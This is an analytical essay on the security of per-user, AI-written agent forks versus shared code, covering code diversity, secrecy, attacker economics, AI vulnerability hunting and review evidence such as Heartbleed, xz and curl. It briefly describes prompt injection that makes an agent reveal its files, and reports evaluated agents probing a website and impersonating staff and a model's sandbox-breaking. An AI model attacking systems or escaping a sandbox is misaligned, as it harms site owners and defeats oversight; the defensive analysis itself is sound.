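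Coding models largely remove the first obstacle. In *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat*, Madhavapeddy (2026) proposes using them to vary code wherever a specification leaves room. The idea was a response to Claude Mythos Preview, which had combined four vulnerabilities into a single browser exploit. Developers would still specify and prove the most critical parts of a program, such as its cryptography. For the rest, coding agents would make different permissible choices in each build, such as how to order data in a packet or how a parser handles unusual input. This could produce millions of slightly different implementations, and a service would change a little whenever somebody redeployed it.

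Madhavapeddy calls this "stochastic code generation" and expects it to make attacks harder to reuse. The proposal is speculative, and Madhavapeddy reports no tests of it. Parsers are a promising place to apply it because they often have flaws in how they handle unusual input. The proposal also includes regular changes to the code, which per-user code lacks.

But a flaw in the specification would survive every rebuild. So would a mistake that coding models make repeatedly, unless the process steered them away from it. The design choices would also have to be random. A model that was only asked for something different might keep producing the same few designs, so a build program could list several acceptable ones, pick one with a random number generator and tell the model to write it. Each rebuild could also introduce new flaws, so the method depends on good tests, as Madhavapeddy acknowledges.

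### How per-user code measures up

Per-user code changes many details, such as podcast controls, but few that attacks depend on. Even a random name for the attachments folder wouldn't protect the parent from the malicious attachment, because the attacker's file name points to a system folder, which is in the same place on every similar machine. Changes to how a harness parses messages or checks commands would matter more, but owners rarely have a reason to ask for those.

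When a relevant detail differs between forks, the choice usually reflects the coding model's tendencies. If models choose among five names for the memory file but use one of them 60% of the time, an attacker who tries that name first is right on 60% of forks. With five equally likely names, the first guess would be right on 20% of forks, and with a 16-bit random name, on about 0.0015%.

Several small differences can combine into a large one, but only if an attack has to match them all at once. Five details with four equally likely options each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, but an attacker who can test each detail separately needs at most 5 × 4 = 20 tries. Evans and colleagues make the same point about combining randomized defenses.

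A fork's code may also not stay secret. An owner can keep it unpublished, but the agent can often read its own files and settings, and a prompt injection may make it describe them. A leaked detail stays useful to attackers for a long time, because the code changes only when the owner requests a change or installs an update. Address-space randomization, by contrast, draws new values whenever a program starts. Rewriting a fork that often would be expensive, and each rewrite could break a working feature.

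A common program can meet these conditions without different source code for each user. For instance, its maintainers could add keyed tool names once, and each installation would generate its own key when it first started. Birman and Schneider recommended this combination of common source and automated diversity. NanoClaw's maintainers could do the same in the core that its forks inherit.

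## Unpublished code and the cost of attacking one user

A private fork has some protection even without randomization, because attackers have usually never seen its code. This protection comes from secrecy, and a program can have either secrecy or diversity without the other.

| | Attackers can get the code | Attackers cannot get the code |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone runs the same program | OpenClaw: the attacker searches a copy, and a flaw affects every user | An online service whose program never leaves the company's servers: the attacker probes the live service, and a flaw affects every user |
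| Each user's program differs | A fork on a public site: the attacker searches a copy to reach one victim | An unpublished fork: the attacker probes the live agent to reach one victim |

An unpublished NanoClaw fork is only partly secret, because its core and adapters come from a public repository. An attacker can study those parts without seeing the fork, so only the private layer is unknown.

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains a description of it. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should be secure against an attacker who knows everything about it except the key. Designs are hard to keep secret, and replacing one that has leaked is harder than changing a key.

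Kerckhoffs's principle allows a design to stay unpublished, and it is compatible with secrecy making attacks harder. Kerckhoffs was also concerned with a system that many people share, where one leak exposes them all, whereas a leaked fork exposes mainly its owner. The principle still implies that the owner's fork should withstand an attacker who has read it. Any extra work for an attacker who hasn't read it is a bonus, and the size of that bonus depends on the attacker's costs.

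### Schneier's case for custom software

Bruce Schneier's essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) makes an optimistic case for the security of programs that a model writes on demand. Such software has no mass market, so an exploit for it reaches few victims. Attackers generally have no code to analyze, and flaws in a short-lived program last only as long as the program is in use.

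Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on open-source programs, where flaws are easier to find. Commercial programs may not be much safer, because Schneier believes models will soon find flaws in a shipped product without its source code. Custom software avoids both problems as long as no copy of it circulates.

According to the essay, an attacker can spread the cost of finding a flaw in common software across many targets, while fixing it often requires several vendors to cooperate. Defenders can spread their own costs by sharing what they find. If they don't, each has to pay for its own search, but Schneier thinks the diversity of instant software still favors them.

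Schneier cautions that much instant software will stay on networks for a long time, and that some of it will end up in shared libraries, where attackers can download it. Instant software is also generally full of vulnerabilities today, because models write insecure code and the people who prompt them don't understand security. His example, OpenClaw, is a common program, so it illustrates the weakness of machine-written code better than that of custom code. Schneier leaves open how much better models will get at writing secure code and whether anyone will ever solve prompt injection.

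The parent's school-mail assistant doesn't benefit from being short-lived, since it may run for years with access to a mailbox. The other two benefits do apply to flaws in its private layer, but only while attacking one household at a time isn't worthwhile for attackers.

### When an attack pays

Suppose an attacker sends one exploit to N installations. It works on a share f of them, and each victim is worth v to the attacker. Developing the exploit costs D, and each attempt costs c. The attack pays when:

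f·N·v > D + N·c

A tailored attack needs a new flaw for each victim. If finding a flaw in one installation and writing an exploit for it costs D₁, the attack pays when:

v > D₁ + c

The following figures are invented. There are 10,000 users, each worth $50 to an attacker. A common exploit costs $100,000 to develop, an attempt costs 10 cents, and every installation has a flaw.

| Population and attack | Income | Cost | Profit |
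|---|---|---|---|
| Common program, one exploit (f = 1) | $500,000 | $101,000 | $399,000 |
| Forks, one exploit (f = 0.001) | $500 | $101,000 | −$100,500 |
| Forks, tailored attacks (D₁ = $5,000) | $500,000 | about $50 million | about −$49.5 million |
| Forks, tailored attacks (D₁ = $20) | $500,000 | $201,000 | $299,000 |

The single exploit is no longer profitable once f falls below about 0.2. Whether diversity then protects users depends on D₁, even when the forks are equally different from each other. If D₁ is $5,000, no attack is profitable, so diversity protects everyone. If D₁ is $20, the attacker still makes three quarters of the profit they would have made from the common program.

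D₁ also falls as the share of forks with flaws, q, rises. If searching one fork costs $5 and the search finds every flaw, an attacker has to search 1/q forks on average to find a flawed one. D₁ is then $50 at q = 0.1, which leaves the attack just short of profitable, and about $33 at q = 0.15, which makes it profitable.

### Why most people escape targeted attacks

The computer scientist Cormac Herley has long argued that attackers' costs protect most internet users better than the users' own precautions do. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) starts from the condition that a criminal's average gain must exceed the average cost, which includes the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into money.

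An attack is scalable in Herley's sense if doubling the number of targets raises its total cost very little, as with mass spam. The cost of a non-scalable attack grows in proportion to the number of targets, as when a criminal researches each victim by hand. Tailored attacks on forks would be non-scalable even if a model did all the work, because attacking 20,000 forks would take twice as much computing as attacking 10,000. But models lower the cost per victim, and the attack becomes worthwhile once that cost is below v.

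For most victims, v is low. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. According to Herley, criminals could buy access to compromised machines in developed countries by the thousand for about 10 to 18 cents each. The $50 in the example is therefore a high estimate, unless access to an agent's mailbox is worth much more than access to an ordinary computer.

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains why attackers put special effort into only a few people. An attacker who works on victims one by one reaches far fewer people than one who attacks at scale, so each victim has to be worth more than average. Targeting individuals therefore works only if value is concentrated in a few people and the attacker can tell from outside who they are. Fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth, so a targeted attacker who wants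 money ignores nearly everyone.

Finding the right victims is also hard. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a profit. The attacker must then find a visible trait that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) shows that as good targets become rarer, the share of them that an attacker can profitably pursue drops sharply. An attacker looking for flawed agents has the same problem, because they can't tell from an email address whether a household runs a NanoClaw fork.

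Models could change both sides of this calculation. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that attackers have had to choose between reaching many people cheaply and studying a few in depth, and that models may let them do both. In one test, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the email of about 150 employees of the collapsed energy company Enron, and with no further help it identified one who was having an affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Running that model on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per person. A criminal who can read a whole mailbox that cheaply may be able to raise v well above the price of a compromised machine.

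### What a search costs when the code is available

The same researchers tested whether models make little-used software worth attacking. They chose 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find vulnerabilities in the source code. It flagged 54 extensions. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19 vulnerabilities, three of them high-severity.

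The model cost $270, or $1.35 per extension, about $14 per confirmed flaw and $90 per serious flaw. That $90 works out to 10 cents per user for an extension with 900 users, but for a fork with one user it is all spent on that user, which is more than the invented v of $50.

Checking the model's reports by hand would probably have cost more than running the model. If each of the 54 reports took an hour to check and an hour cost $50 (both invented figures), checking would have cost $2,700, ten times as much as the model. The models of early 2025 couldn't do the checking themselves, because proving that an exploit worked often meant creating accounts or taking other actions on real websites.

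Newer models do much more of the work of finding vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of a model that the company at first gave only to selected partners. Each run started with a short request to find a vulnerability, and the model then read the code and ran the program to check suspected flaws. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine over the network. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

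OpenBSD has a strong reputation for security, and people have inspected it for decades. A fork's private layer is much smaller, and perhaps nobody has read it, so an attacker who had the code would probably need far fewer than a thousand runs. A run costs under $20, so a D₁ of $20 is plausible for a flaw that one run can find.

Exploits have become easier to write as well. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a repeat of the test. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find ways to take over a program remotely and had a working exploit the next morning.

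These are Anthropic's own results, but outside evidence supports much of the claim. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Companies reported many more flaws after its release, but they may also have spent much more on looking. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the code library curl, which other AI tools had already searched.

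The progress in exploit development may matter more for tailored attacks. A model that can write a working exploit can also check whether a suspected flaw is real, which removes much of the labor the extension study required. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview also produced fewer false alarms than earlier models.

### Searching without the code

Most of these results don't test Schneier's point about secrecy, because the model had the source code. Mythos Preview also found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems by reconstructing plausible source code from their compiled form, but it needed a copy of each program to do this. An attacker targeting the parent's unpublished fork has no copy, and can only send messages to the agent and watch what happens.

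Models have become good at testing running programs too. XBOW (2026), which sells automated security testing, measured how many known flaws in real applications each model missed. GPT-5 missed 40%, Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. In June 2026 XBOW reported that GPT-5.5 without source code did better than GPT-5 with it. Source code still helped GPT-5.5, so keeping it secret had some value, but withholding it made less difference than upgrading from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

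XBOW has an interest in showing that automated attacks work. An application that answers every request is also easier to test than the parent's assistant. If the assistant never replies to strangers, an attacker learns nothing from an email that fails. Each attempt also leaves a message in the inbox, so a thousand strange attachments might alert the parent. An attacker with a copy of the code can instead run as many trials as the budget allows without anyone noticing.

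But the attacker can do some of the work in advance. The core and adapters are public, and for the private layer the attacker could ask the same coding model to write the feature a hundred times. A mistake that appears in 40 of the versions is worth trying on real forks, because many of them may share it even though no outsider has seen their code. An attacker could also try a prompt injection that makes the agent reveal its files.

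Models may be weaker on unusual software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* suggests that Mythos is probably least able to find flaws in software unlike its training data, such as that in medical devices and specialized banking systems, although an attacker who knows the field could make up for this. NanoClaw forks don't fit this category well, because a coding model writes their private code around a public core.

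Carlini and colleagues distinguish defenses that create a hard barrier from those that only make an attack tedious, and they expect the second kind to weaken as models do the tedious work. Keeping code unpublished is mostly the second kind of defense. A container is closer to a hard barrier, and it still works against an attacker who has read the user's fork.

### How fast the cost falls

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the price of a given benchmark score fell 13-fold a year on average across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell about 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

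If D₁ starts at $5,000 and falls 13-fold a year, it drops below $50 in about 1.8 years. At 5-fold a year, it takes about 2.9 years. A defense that depends on D₁ staying high could therefore fail while a single agent is still in use, even if the agent doesn't change. At the same two rates, the cost of running the model in the extension study would have fallen from $90 per serious flaw in May 2025 to between about $2 and $7 by December 2026.

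These calculations assume that the cost of finding flaws falls as fast as the cost of answering exam questions, which nobody has shown. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. Human labor also doesn't get cheaper nearly as fast. If each victim requires an hour of an attacker's time at $60, D₁ can't fall below $60 however cheap models become, and a victim worth $50 is unprofitable to attack.

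Attackers would therefore have to automate nearly everything to profit from ordinary households. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that in May 2026 early users still found the strongest models worked best alongside experienced researchers. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes as better at finding flaws.

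Restrictions on the best models may delay attackers, but probably not for long. By June 2026, some open-source models found flaws about as well as Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones.

### Attacks that adapt to their targets

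Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, predicted that attackers might search for vulnerabilities during an attack instead of months beforehand. That would be a serious problem for forks, since an attacker wouldn't need to know anything about a fork before reaching it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since observed Mythos Preview find and exploit flaws on its own in multi-stage attacks on test networks, work that would take professionals days.

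Real intrusions show similar persistence. *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Most led nowhere, but the agents dropped failed approaches, returned to earlier leads and eventually combined several ordinary weaknesses into a working attack. In another company's case, an attacker with AI help did an estimated two weeks of work in under ten hours. Lorica advises companies to reconsider any defense that depends on obscurity or on attackers losing patience.

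Those targets were organizations, which can be worth far more than $50 to an attacker. Evidence about ordinary people is more reassuring. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But the polls were only three months apart, and few of those adults would have had a per-user agent to attack.

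*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported attacks that involved AI, includes 80 attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Of the 289 attacks listed since 2023, AI ran 25 on its own and assisted a person in 197. The list counts published reports, so part of the growth may come from greater attention. But the list suggests that most attackers still spend their own time on each attack, and this demand on their time protects low-value targets.

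The profit calculation doesn't apply to someone who attacks a particular person out of spite, or to agents that attack by accident. In October 2026, agents taking part in an outside evaluation probed a small research institute's website and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026). The agents accessed no private data.

### Who pays for the defender's search

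Cheap models can also help defenders. The owner of a fork has the source code, can search it for flaws before the agent goes online, and can fix a flaw without writing an exploit for it. If the owner and the attacker use the same model, the owner should find many of the flaws that the attacker would.

But the owner has to decide that the search is worth paying for. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fork has a 10% chance of a flaw, an attacker has a 10% chance of targeting it, a successful attack would cost the owner $500, and a search finds 90% of flaws. The search then prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × $500 = $4.50, so it isn't worth $20. If 10,000 people share a program, a much more thorough search for $20,000 costs them $2 each, which is worth it even if it finds no more flaws than the $20 search.

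Someone also has to organize the search for flaws, as companies have done for important shared software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model usage credits to Project Glasswing, which searches widely used programs for flaws. Epoch AI (2026) reports Anthropic's count of more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities from the project, and notes that the wider rise in reported flaws may come partly from greater interest in looking for them.

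Nobody has a similar reason to search the parent's fork. Carlini and colleagues point out that even honest researchers rarely examine programs with only hundreds or thousands of users, because such work earns little recognition and small projects rarely pay for reports. When they reported the flaws in the browser extensions, one developer replied and fixed the problem, and the rest didn't answer. Outsiders can't examine an unpublished fork at all. In *Y2K 2.0* (2026), Anil Dash describes how shared code spread the work of security review over a large community. He expects attackers to offer each person "a personalized attack" instead of using the same attack on everybody.

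For a small private layer, the owner's knowledge and effort may be a bigger obstacle than the price of a vulnerability search. Searching one browser extension cost $1.35 in 2025, and at that price a search would be worth it in the example above. The parent would still have to know that the fork needs a search, repeat it after each change and judge whether the proposed fix breaks anything. NanoClaw's maintainers could take over some of this work by having the coding model run a security check whenever it customizes a fork. Owners would then share a search method, but each would still pay for the computing.

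Sharing the results would help much less. A warning about a flaw in one fork helps other owners only if their forks have the same flaw, and then an attacker can probably exploit it in all of them. If every fork's flaws are unique, attackers and defenders both have to search each fork separately. Schneier's essay counts both shared discoveries and diverse code as advantages for the defense, but sharing discoveries helps less as the flaws become more different.

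## Do many reviewers find the flaws in shared code?

The owner of a fork has to organize any search for its flaws, while users of a shared program expect a community to do it for them. The best-known argument for relying on a community is in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997), an essay about how volunteers built the Linux operating system. Eric Raymond wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and called this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. His more careful version is that, with enough testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone".

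Having many potential reviewers protects users from attackers only if the code is public, people read it, and those readers find security flaws. OpenClaw and NanoClaw's core meet the first condition, but an unpublished fork does not. The other two conditions depend on how people behave.

Raymond was mostly thinking of bugs that users run into. A program crashes, one person reports it, and another works out why. Torvalds told Raymond that finding a problem is harder than fixing it. Security flaws are even harder to find, because the program works normally until somebody attacks it. The school sends files with ordinary names, so the unchecked file name in the parent's assistant would never cause trouble. A million users might never report it, so somebody has to look for it deliberately.

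### Why thirty reviewers may find only half the flaws

If thirty reviewers work independently and each has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, the probability that they all miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Together they would find about 96% of the flaws.

Now suppose that half of the flaws are impossible for any reviewer to find, and that each reviewer has a 20% chance of finding each of the others. A single reviewer still finds 10% of all the flaws on average, but thirty reviewers find only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8³⁰), or about 50%.

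| Reviewers | Found if all flaws are equally hard | Found if half are too hard for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 24% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 30 | 96% | 50% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 50% |

The first three reviewers find about the same amount either way, so a project can't tell from early results how much it is missing. In the second case, more reviewers of the same kind add little after the tenth, and one person with a different skill could add more than another ninety of them would. Shared review still finds far more than a single reviewer does, since even 50% is five times as much.

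### What reviewers notice

In 2013 researchers hired 30 developers to read the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. One type was SQL injection, in which text from a visitor becomes part of a database command. None of the developers found all seven vulnerabilities, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between developers may have come from how readily they reported flaws.

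Those developers knew they were looking for security flaws. In everyday code review, a colleague reads a proposed change before it is added to the code and has many other things to check. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and found that most didn't immediately mention security as something they focus on. In a set of cases from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, only about 1% of reviewers' comments dealt with security.

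Another experiment tested whether reviewers notice missing input checks, the mistake in the attachment example. Its 146 participants, most of them software developers, did much better when the code made a possible attack easy to see. Prompting them to look again helped, but many still missed the flaw when no familiar attack was visible. A line that saves a file under the name it arrived with looks harmless, so I expect many reviewers to approve it.

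### More developers and more vulnerabilities

In three software projects, files that many developers had changed were more likely to have vulnerabilities, the opposite of what we would expect if extra people made code safer. Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams studied a version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in 2009. Files changed by at least nine developers were 16 times as likely to contain a known vulnerability as files changed by fewer, according to the abstract in the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Publications*. A year later they added the PHP programming language and the network tool Wireshark. In all three projects, files changed by six or more developers were at least four times more likely to be vulnerable.

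The projects in Meneely's *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* varied widely in size, from 19 developers for Wireshark to 557 for Linux. Only 3% to 6% of the files had a known vulnerability. Meneely calls the other files "neutral" instead of safe because they might contain undiscovered flaws.

The result doesn't show that extra developers cause flaws, because important files attract more changes and probably more people looking for vulnerabilities. Changing a file also isn't the same as reviewing it. In 2014 Meneely and other colleagues measured review directly, using 159,254 code reviews from Chromium and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size, perhaps because developers ask more people to review risky code. But files were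 less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities, which suggests that relevant experience matters more than the number of reviewers.

Who writes the changes also matters. Meneely and colleagues traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to 124 changes, and found that a change was twice as likely to have contributed to a vulnerability if its author was new to the code. The many newcomers who worked on OpenClaw 2.0 could notice mistakes, but were also more likely to make them.

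### Where the searching happens

Companies also pay outsiders to search, through bug bounty programs that reward each valid report. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programs on HackerOne. Rewarded bugs grew as the 1.1th power of the number of researchers, so a program with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded bugs. Each researcher found only a limited number of bugs in any one program. Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers have different skills and ways of thinking, and that each soon runs out of bugs they can find, leaving the rest to others.

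This is some of the better evidence for Raymond, but the data came from rewards, so it probably leaves out people who searched and found nothing. That omission alone would make the two numbers rise together.

Researchers' attention to a bug bounty program also fades. The rate of discoveries fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, so the rate at ten months would be about 40% of the rate at one month. For each new program that opened in a given month, each existing program received about 1.2 fewer reports. A fork with one user could offer researchers flaws that are easy to find, but no money or reputation.

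Most public code doesn't attract even casual interest. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 10.3 million of about 125 million GitHub repositories have ever received a star, the site's version of a "like". Publishing a fork would therefore do little to get it reviewed.

Flaws last for years even in code that many people read. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated how long 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 popular open-source projects stayed in the code before they were fixed. The average was about four years, and project averages ranged from about two years in Chromium to seven in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt traffic.

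The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which an old flaw is no more likely to disappear in the coming year than a new one. With a four-year average, about 22% of the remaining flaws disappear each year, 29% last more than five years and 8% last more than ten. True lifetimes are probably longer, because the sample contains only flaws that somebody eventually found. In a fork that nobody inspects, a flaw lasts until the owner happens to replace the code around it.

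### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, became public in April 2014. A client could check that its connection was still open by sending a short message and stating its length, and the server would send the message back. But the server didn't compare the stated length with the real one. A client could send one byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

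The Heartbleed flaw was in use in OpenSSL for two years, a fairly short time for an OpenSSL flaw, and anyone could have read the faulty lines. Few programs were more important for outsiders to check, yet OpenSSL had only one full-time developer, and the person who reviewed the change missed the mistake. Heartbleed is therefore strong evidence against the assumption that people read important code just because they can. It is weaker evidence against the idea that readers find flaws once they look, since a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently at about the same time.

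The backdoor in xz, a compression tool that most versions of Linux include, was an attack on the review process. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to xz for about two years, won the trust of its only maintainer, who was overstretched, and became a co-maintainer. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden way into machines that accept remote logins. The malicious code was inside files that looked like test data, and the script that activated it was only in the packaged release, so people who read the public repository couldn't see the whole attack.

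Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the backdoor had reached the stable versions of most major Linux distributions. This is close to what Raymond described, since one of many users noticed a symptom and had the source code and skill to explain it. But it also took luck, because a faster backdoor might have gone unnoticed. The reviewers who should have caught it had trusted its author.

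A fork's private layer has no maintainer role for an impostor to gain, but NanoClaw's core does, and a backdoor there could be harder to notice than the one in xz. Freund noticed the xz backdoor because he knew how long a login should take, whereas a NanoClaw owner whose agent slows down might reasonably blame the last feature they asked for.

### Reading an agent in an afternoon

Cohen responds to the shortage of reviewers by making the program small. In February 2026, when NanoClaw had about 3,000 lines, Cohen wrote that a competent developer could review all of it in an afternoon. If an afternoon is five hours, that is ten lines a minute. At the same pace, the 29,300 lines listed for NanoClaw in October would take 49 hours, and OpenClaw's 434,453 would take 724 hours, or about 18 working weeks.

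Eighteen weeks of reading is a lot for one person, but divided among the 933 contributors to OpenClaw 2.0, it comes to about 47 minutes each. However, nobody assigns each contributor a share of the code, and a reader can find some flaws only by knowing how two distant parts work together.

Line counts also leave out code that the owner depends on. NanoClaw's 3,000 lines don't include Anthropic's Agent SDK, the ready-made package it uses to run agents. Line counts are a poor guide to quality, too. Several programmers discussing Cohen's post on the site Hacker News made this point about people who promote AI coding tools by how many lines the tools produce.

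A more serious objection to per-user code is that each user's additions have one reader or none. The parent in our example may not be able to read code. This matters less for the core, which other people can read, but nobody else will ever see the private layer. However, one Hacker News commenter with 20 years of experience had a model write a password manager, reviewed the code throughout, and thought it nearly as good as their own. Another commenter found that AI saved the most time on prototypes, where they didn't care about understanding the code. If that is typical, owners who read their per-user code properly give up much of its convenience.

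A rough calculation shows how code size and review trade off. Suppose, using invented figures, that common code starts with one serious flaw per 10,000 lines and private code starts with ten. The owner finds 10% of the flaws in the private layer, and reviewers find either 50% or 96% of those in common code, as in the two cases above. The table shows the average number of flaws left.

| Program | Reviewers find 50% | Reviewers find 96% |
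|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 22 | 1.8 |
| NanoClaw, core only | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| NanoClaw with 1,000 private lines | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| NanoClaw with 3,000 private lines | 4.2 | 2.8 |

The table supports Cohen's argument, because a program fifteen times as large needs very good review just to have as few flaws, but only while the private layer stays small. If review of common code is good, a fork with 3,000 private lines has more flaws than OpenClaw, and nearly all of them are in the private code, which nobody else can check. The table also favors NanoClaw, because it is based on the assumption that NanoClaw's core is reviewed as thoroughly as OpenClaw.

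### Why a count of reported flaws doesn't settle it

The number of flaws that outsiders have reported in OpenClaw and in NanoClaw depends on how hard people have looked as well as on how bad the code is. Alexopoulos and colleagues say it is futile to argue about code quality from raw counts.

Suppose OpenClaw had 100 flaws and outsiders had reported 60 of them, while NanoClaw had 20 and outsiders had reported two. Judged by the number of reports, OpenClaw would look thirty times as bad. But if the maintainers fixed every reported flaw, OpenClaw would have 40 left and NanoClaw 18, and OpenClaw's users would have gained far more from review. The private layer of a fork would look flawless, because outsiders can't report flaws in code they have never seen.

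A fairer test would have the same reviewers spend the same time on each program and on a sample of private layers.

### AI reviewers and the maintainers of curl

AI tools now do much of the searching for flaws in popular open-source code. This work is unusually well documented for curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, because its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes about the project almost every week. People have been inspecting curl for decades, and it has more than 20 billion installations.

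For most of 2025, AI mainly gave curl extra work. Many people sent in reports that a model had made up, describing functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. In one week that December, curl received twelve reports through HackerOne and confirmed none, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*. But a week earlier, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* had noted that AI tools found all three vulnerabilities curl was about to announce. The difference was in how people used the tools. At the end of January 2026, curl closed its bug bounty, which had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019.

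Then the reports got better and more frequent. By May 2026 they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). In June curl announced a vulnerability that readers had missed since it entered the code in March 2001, as Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026* reports. By October the reports were typically accurate, and Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, explained that the project couldn't in good conscience ignore them just because of how people had found the flaws.

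A large batch in November shows what accurate means here. Anthropic runs a service called OSS Scanner that checks important open-source projects, and curl had asked to join. On 5 November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, rating one of them medium and the rest low, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The curl team sorted them as follows:

| Curl team's verdict | Reports |
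|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security impact | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they use the word "vulnerability" far too readily. The one report that was completely wrong had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

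People still have to make these judgments. Stenberg's October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe reports as easy to generate and hard to process. Each takes hours or days to assess, few include a fix, and people who run the same tools send duplicates. Later that month, about ten new reports arrived each day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Even at two hours each, that would be about 20 hours of work a day for a small team.

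The project responded by doing most of the work in public. Since 26 October it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly, and it handles only the serious ones in private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls this a survival strategy and hopes that more people will help assess and document the reports. Attackers can also read the public reports before the flaws are fixed.

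### Different tools find different flaws

A program can still have flaws after an AI reviewer finds nothing more to report. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg posted that both Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had nothing left to report on curl. Fort (2026) writes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the security company AISLE then ran its own system and sent in 29 reports, six of which became published vulnerabilities.

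AISLE sells this service, and the comparison favors it. If curl had already fixed what the other tools found, only flaws that those tools had missed were left, and AISLE may have spent more on its search. The result still fits what Maillart and colleagues found with people. A new reviewer with a different method can find flaws that the previous ones couldn't, while thirty people with the same tool mostly send duplicates.

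This favors common code, because a well-known project gets many different reviewers without asking. The owner of a fork has only the tool they pay for. If that tool sent the parent a list like curl's, they would have no easy way to pick out the five vulnerabilities. They could tell a coding model to fix everything, which would probably repair most of the real problems but might also apply the one patch that creates a new flaw.

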